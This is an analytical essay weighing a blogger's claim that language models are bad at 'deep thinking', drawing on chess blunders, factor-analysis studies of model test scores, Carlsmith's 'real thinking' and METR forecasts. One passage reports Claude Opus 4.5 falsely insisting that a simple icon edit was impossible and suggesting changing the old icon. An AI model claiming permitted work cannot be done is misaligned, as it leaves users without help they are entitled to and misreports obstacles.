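Something can be real even if the explanation for it is wrong. Naval doctors knew that lemon juice cured scurvy, but many of them thought the acid was responsible. The mistake mattered later, when the Royal Navy switched to limes, which are about as acidic but contain much less vitamin C. Lunt could likewise be right that models lack something important but explain it wrongly, which could lead engineers to build the wrong network.

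### Lunt's replies

Lunt agreed that being able to modify one's representations while reasoning "enables deep thinking", and that models are bad at it. On this view, the commenter had described part of what makes deep thinking possible, not an alternative to it. This answer is reasonable, if incomplete, because a property can depend on several things and still be measured as one, as a car's acceleration depends on its engine, weight and tyres.

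Lunt conceded more about the architecture, narrowing the claim that working memory is "completely wiped" to a complaint about the widest vectors inside the feed-forward parts. The commenter called this a retreat, and argued that those parts are wide because they store a lot of knowledge and that they only need to pass on the relevant knowledge. Newer designs even include a gate that lets the network erase some of the wide vector.

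Lunt answered that the two core points, too much width and no recurrence, didn't depend on the argument about memory. In a comment from January 2026, Lunt put more emphasis on models not updating their weights while thinking. Lunt also admitted having less to say about architecture than about how badly the models work in practice. By then, Lunt's explanation had become quite similar to the commenter's "learning while problem solving".

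Lunt is less consistent about whether the distinction is fundamental. In a footnote to the post, Lunt wrote, "I don't actually know if shallow and deep thinking are fundamentally different", and added that they only need to be different in practice. In the comments, Lunt called the distinction "real and fundamental". Lunt may have become more confident in between, but based the stronger claim on time complexity, and that argument doesn't work. The footnote's position is better because it requires only that the label "deep" helps predict what a thinker will and won't manage.

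### What a single property would look like

If depth were one property, different ways of measuring it would agree. Thinkers who looked far ahead would also tend to grasp structure, learn as they worked and have new ideas. Something that improved one of these abilities would improve the others, because they would share a cause. We wouldn't find thinkers who were excellent at one and very poor at another.

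Psychologists call that last kind of case a dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence that two abilities are separate. A child who can add but can't multiply, for example, may just find multiplication harder. The evidence is much stronger when a second person has the opposite pattern, because then neither ability can simply be a harder version of the other.

The case of Henry Molaison shows that a person can lose one mental ability and keep closely related ones. After brain surgery in 1953, he could still reason well, scoring above average on an intelligence test, but he couldn't form lasting memories of new events. Even his ability to learn was partly intact. When Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before.

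Here is how some familiar cases come out on the five senses of depth:

| Case | Many steps in a row | Lookahead | Grasp of structure | Learning during the problem | New insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue playing chess | Yes | Yes | Only what its designers put in | No | No |
| AlphaGo Zero playing Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaGo Zero's network with the search switched off | Few | No | Yes | No | No |
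| A person doing a long sum | Yes | No | Hardly needed | Hardly any | No |
| A quick, original joke | Few conscious ones | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its weights | Debatable |
| OpenAI's model disproving Erdős's conjecture | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Only in its text | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Lunt would say that a quick joke usually comes from a familiar format or from luck. AlphaGo Zero can play a move no one has seen before, but Lunt counts that as using insights from training.

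A system can have either lookahead or a grasp of structure without the other. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and relied on its designers for its knowledge of chess. AlphaGo Zero's network can play without looking ahead. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind rated it 3,055 when it played that way and 5,185 when it searched. The earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion was rated 3,144 with search. AlphaGo Zero's network had therefore learned enough about the structure of Go to play nearly as well as that program without examining future moves.

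Thinking can also take many steps in a row without producing a new idea, as with the long sum, or produce a new idea in what seems to the person like hardly any steps, as with the joke.

Deep Blue shows that lookahead and grasp of structure are different things, but that doesn't prove that people use a separate mechanism for each. They might use one mechanism for both, just as a sparrow gets both lift and thrust by flapping its wings, even though an aeroplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from its engines.

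It is therefore better to look for dissociations among people and among language models separately. People who had more time per move at four-in-a-row planned further ahead but played no better. Claude Opus 4.5 could chain three facts perfectly when they were in the prompt but often failed to chain two from memory. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model caught up with the larger one on reasoning tasks when allowed to think for longer, but not on tests of knowledge.

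Lunt makes this kind of argument too in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*. Lunt reasons that a more intelligent player should win at every kind of game. GPT-5 seemed better than people at simple games and worse at complex ones, so Lunt concludes that something besides general intelligence had to be involved. The results were too limited to establish that pattern. But if uneven performance across games is a reason to divide intelligence into shallow and deep, then uneven performance across tasks that need deep thinking is a reason to divide deep thinking too.

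### A general ability in test scores

The best evidence on the other side comes from a statistical method developed to study people. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, was responsible. Researchers have since applied this method to language models, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests.

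The usual calculation finds the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, this average captures (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variation. For five tests, that share is 20% if the tests are uncorrelated and 90% if every correlation is 0.875.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five common tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. For people, the figure is typically 40 to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten tests. A 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66%.

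There are several reasons not to conclude that depth is one property, even though the evidence looks like what we would expect if a single ability made models good or bad at everything.

One is the choice of tests. The five in Krakauer's main analysis ask for things like facts, school mathematics and short programs, and Lunt would call nearly all of this shallow thinking. None of the five measures whether a model learns over the course of a problem or finds a new idea, so we can't use them to find out whether those abilities correlate with the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly concludes from its own result that many popular tests measure much the same thing. Ilić and Gignac thought their factor resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

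Comparing models from different years also inflates the correlations between their abilities, as Krakauer points out. Models from 2025 are better than models from 2023 at almost everything, for many reasons at once, including more data and better training. Similarly, shoe size and spelling ability are correlated among children of different ages, because older children have bigger feet and have been at school for longer.

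A large general factor can also arise without a general cause, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out about people in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the formula gives a general factor of 64%, about what Ilić and Gignac found, even though there is no general ability in this example.

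Different methods and samples give different results too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so models' scores on one would account for only about a quarter of the variation in their scores on the other.

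The general factor may also be weakening. On four of the tests, Krakauer found that this factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived. A second factor seemed to separate "depth of search" from "breadth of recall". This would make sense if training models to reason improves one much more than the other. But the later group contained only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

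Creativity is closer to what Lunt has in mind, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests it directly. Across 83 models and six domains of creative work, a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. After the researchers statistically removed differences in fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, a single factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variation. So a model's creativity seems to carry over from one domain to another and to involve more than reasoning, which supports treating the ability to produce new ideas as a single ability, separate from reasoning. However, we can't tell from the 76.8% how much variation remained. If reasoning already explained most of the differences, creativity would be only slightly independent of it.

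### A lost queen

Lunt was amazed to see GPT-4.1 lose its queen to a lone king. The mistake is especially useful to study because it is so simple. A king can take a queen only if the queen is on an unguarded neighbouring square.

Suppose White has a king on a1 and a queen on d1, and Black has a king on e5. White has 23 legal moves, and three of them (queen to d4, d5 or d6) let the black king capture the queen. Someone who moved at random would make one of these three moves 13% of the time. If later positions were similar, they would lose the queen within ten moves about three times out of four. Avoiding this mistake takes very little work, because the black king never has more than eight moves, so there are fewer than 200 combinations of a move and a reply to check.

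A model could make this mistake for reasons that correspond to each of the five senses of depth, or simply because it has lost track of where the pieces are. Researchers could tell these apart by collecting a few hundred such positions, changing the prompt in one way at a time, and counting how often the model gives away its queen:

| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result that would point to this cause |
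|---|---|---|
| It has lost track of the board | First ask where each piece is and which squares the king attacks | It answers these questions wrongly |
| Too few steps in a row | Let it write out its reasoning, or have it write the same amount of counting | Reasoning helps but counting doesn't |
| No lookahead | List every reply Black could make to each move | The list prevents the blunder |
| Relying on surface features | Keep the rules but rename the pieces and squares | It blunders more with the new names |
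| No learning during the game | Keep its earlier blunders and their results in the prompt | It goes on blundering at the same rate |
| A missing idea | Add the advice never to leave the queen unguarded next to the king | The advice prevents the blunder, and the model couldn't have stated it beforehand |

More than one change might help. For instance, a model that writes out its reasoning could use the space to look ahead, so the researchers would also need to read what it wrote. The results would still be far more useful than knowing only that the model played badly.

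The last explanation, that the model lacked insight, is the least likely, because GPT-4.1 could surely have said that giving away a queen is a bad idea. It is more plausible that the model lost track of the board, because Lunt's prompts included earlier positions along with the current one, and it may have mixed them up. Writing about experiments with older models, Willison (2024) describes having a model repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one, to help it reconstruct the position. Including three worked examples in the prompt also improved its play a great deal.

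*LLM Chess* (2025) separates some of these causes. It records the quality of a model's moves, whether they are legal, and whether the model attempts actions that don't exist. Over 50 models played against an opponent that moved at random, and many of the best models of the time had trouble winning consistently or even finishing their games. Some of these problems were failures to follow the procedure, which have little to do with chess. Lunt's models could choose from a list of legal moves, so they had less chance to fail this way.

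GPT-5 had a different problem in Lunt's experiment. It spent hours trying and failing to force checkmate with a queen and a knight, then won by promoting a pawn to a second queen. It could evidently recall that the checkmate was possible but couldn't carry it out. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 went wrong for the same reason, and saying that both failed to think deeply makes the difference harder to notice.

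In another complaint, from January 2026, Lunt described asking Claude Opus 4.5 to make the lines of a new icon as thick as those of the icon it was replacing. Claude insisted that this was impossible and suggested, among other things, changing the old icon to match. When Lunt objected, Claude gave a long-winded version of the right answer, which was to use an ordinary setting. Another commenter thought the request was a bit ambiguous. The mistake was silly, but since Claude knew about the setting, avoiding it required only what Lunt calls shallow thinking.

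### In defence of a coarse word

A word can be useful even if it doesn't refer to one specific mechanism. Malaria, flu and infected wounds all cause fever but need different treatments. Even so, knowing that a child has a fever is enough for a nurse to call a doctor.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a coarse distinction between "fake" and "real" thinking. In real thinking, the thinker considers the world and not just their concepts of it, believes in those concepts, thinks afresh instead of by rote, tries to find the truth instead of defending a side, and feels what is at stake. Carlsmith accepts that these features are distinct, but finds them so strongly correlated that a reminder to "really think" brings them all to mind. When Carlsmith was looking for a better name, Claude suggested "surface vs. deep". Carlsmith liked it but kept "fake vs. real", partly because the rudeness of "fake"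 can help wake a person up.

Carlsmith also acknowledges that thinking can have some of these features without the others. Someone who wonders whether they will be late for a meeting usually just wants the right answer and believes in the concept of a meeting, but doesn't need to think about it freshly or feel the stakes. The features may tend to go together because they all help a person learn the truth about things that matter.

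Much the same could be said of deep thinking in people. Someone who works hard on a difficult problem for a week will take many steps, consider what might happen next, look past superficial features and learn something, and may also have a new idea. All of these take time, attention and motivation, so a person who does one usually does some of the others too. A teacher who tells a student to think more deeply is therefore giving vague but meaningful advice.

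This defence works less well for language models, because engineers can supply the ingredients separately. They can give a model more steps without letting it learn, or train its weights on a task that involves no new ideas, so the correlations we see in people are a poor guide to models. Disproving a famous conjecture would make a person better at the next problem, but it wouldn't help a model with fixed weights unless someone gave the model its notes from the first.

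### A forecast that tests the cluster

If "deep" tasks are the ones that AI will master last, the word can help a forecaster predict which jobs are safe, whatever the mechanism. Lunt used it this way, writing that some careers, such as writing fiction and doing AI research, require deep thinking, and that once AI can do one of them, "they all fall", at least in a sense. Until then, only shallow jobs such as transcription would be at risk.

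This is a good test of whether depth is one property, because it predicts that models will become able to do very different tasks at about the same time. Others in the discussion didn't expect that. Several thought models would soon tell funny jokes, or already could, though they agreed with much of the rest of Lunt's list. Lunt found it funny that everyone doubted the part about jokes, and suspected most of them had never tried to write one.

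The results of 2026 don't fit the prediction well so far. Lunt listed important scientific breakthroughs among the things models couldn't do, and models have now produced several in mathematics. There is no comparable evidence that they can write an hour of brilliant stand-up comedy or a great novel. If they do so within the next year or two, Lunt's idea that these abilities arrive together will seem much more plausible.

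One reason for the gap may be that a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a joke is funny. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempted proofs and reward the correct ones, and everyone can agree when it succeeds. If so, a forecaster would do better to ask how easily a computer can check a task's results than how deep the task is.

### Does "deep" mean whatever models can't do yet?

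One commenter accused Lunt of making an argument that had already failed many times. The commenter cited estimates by METR, a group that tests AI systems, of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. By the commenter's figures, this length doubled every seven months at first and every 4.2 months more recently. (METR's November 2026 estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months.) The commenter agreed that the tasks models can't do differ from the ones they can, but wrote that this was just as true before each earlier advance. To predict a plateau, Lunt would have to show that the remaining tasks differ in a way that the earlier ones didn't.

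The commenter added that even a solid proof of a limitation usually shows only that a model can't do something by a particular means. For example, the theory about fixed numbers of layers applies to a model that answers at once, but not to one that writes out its steps.

Lunt denied changing the standard, writing that models "have always been bad at deep thinking" and that test scores had risen because the tests measured something else, such as arithmetic or completing a single word of code. Lunt invited others to devise a measure of deep thinking and show that models were good at it. Until someone did, Lunt wrote, "I haven't been proven wrong, and we can't say either way."

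Part of this answer is fair. Lunt wrote down a list of predictions in 2025 and so risked being wrong, unlike people who redefine "deep" after every advance. Lunt also said in advance that AI would get no credit for a breakthrough "unless it does it by itself". OpenAI's model met that condition when it disproved Erdős's conjecture.

But if nobody can say either way without a measure, Lunt can't say that models are bad at deep thinking, though Lunt called them "essentially shrimp-level" at it in the same reply. Lunt's only measure was personal judgement, which Lunt conceded wouldn't convince anyone else. With personal judgement as the measure, the standard can also rise as models improve, much as memory researchers could once call any well-remembered task "deep".

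The risk is greatest where quality is a matter of taste. When someone mentioned a post arguing that AI could now write pretty good fiction, Lunt replied that people had once been impressed by ChatGPT's poetry because they had no taste in poetry, and that the same was true of its fiction. Lunt expected models to get better at "acceptable" writing but not at "brilliant" writing. This may turn out to be right, but as stated, nobody could show that it was wrong. In a fairer test, one comedian would perform material by models and by professional writers to audiences who didn't know which was which, and everyone would agree beforehand how many laughs counted as success.
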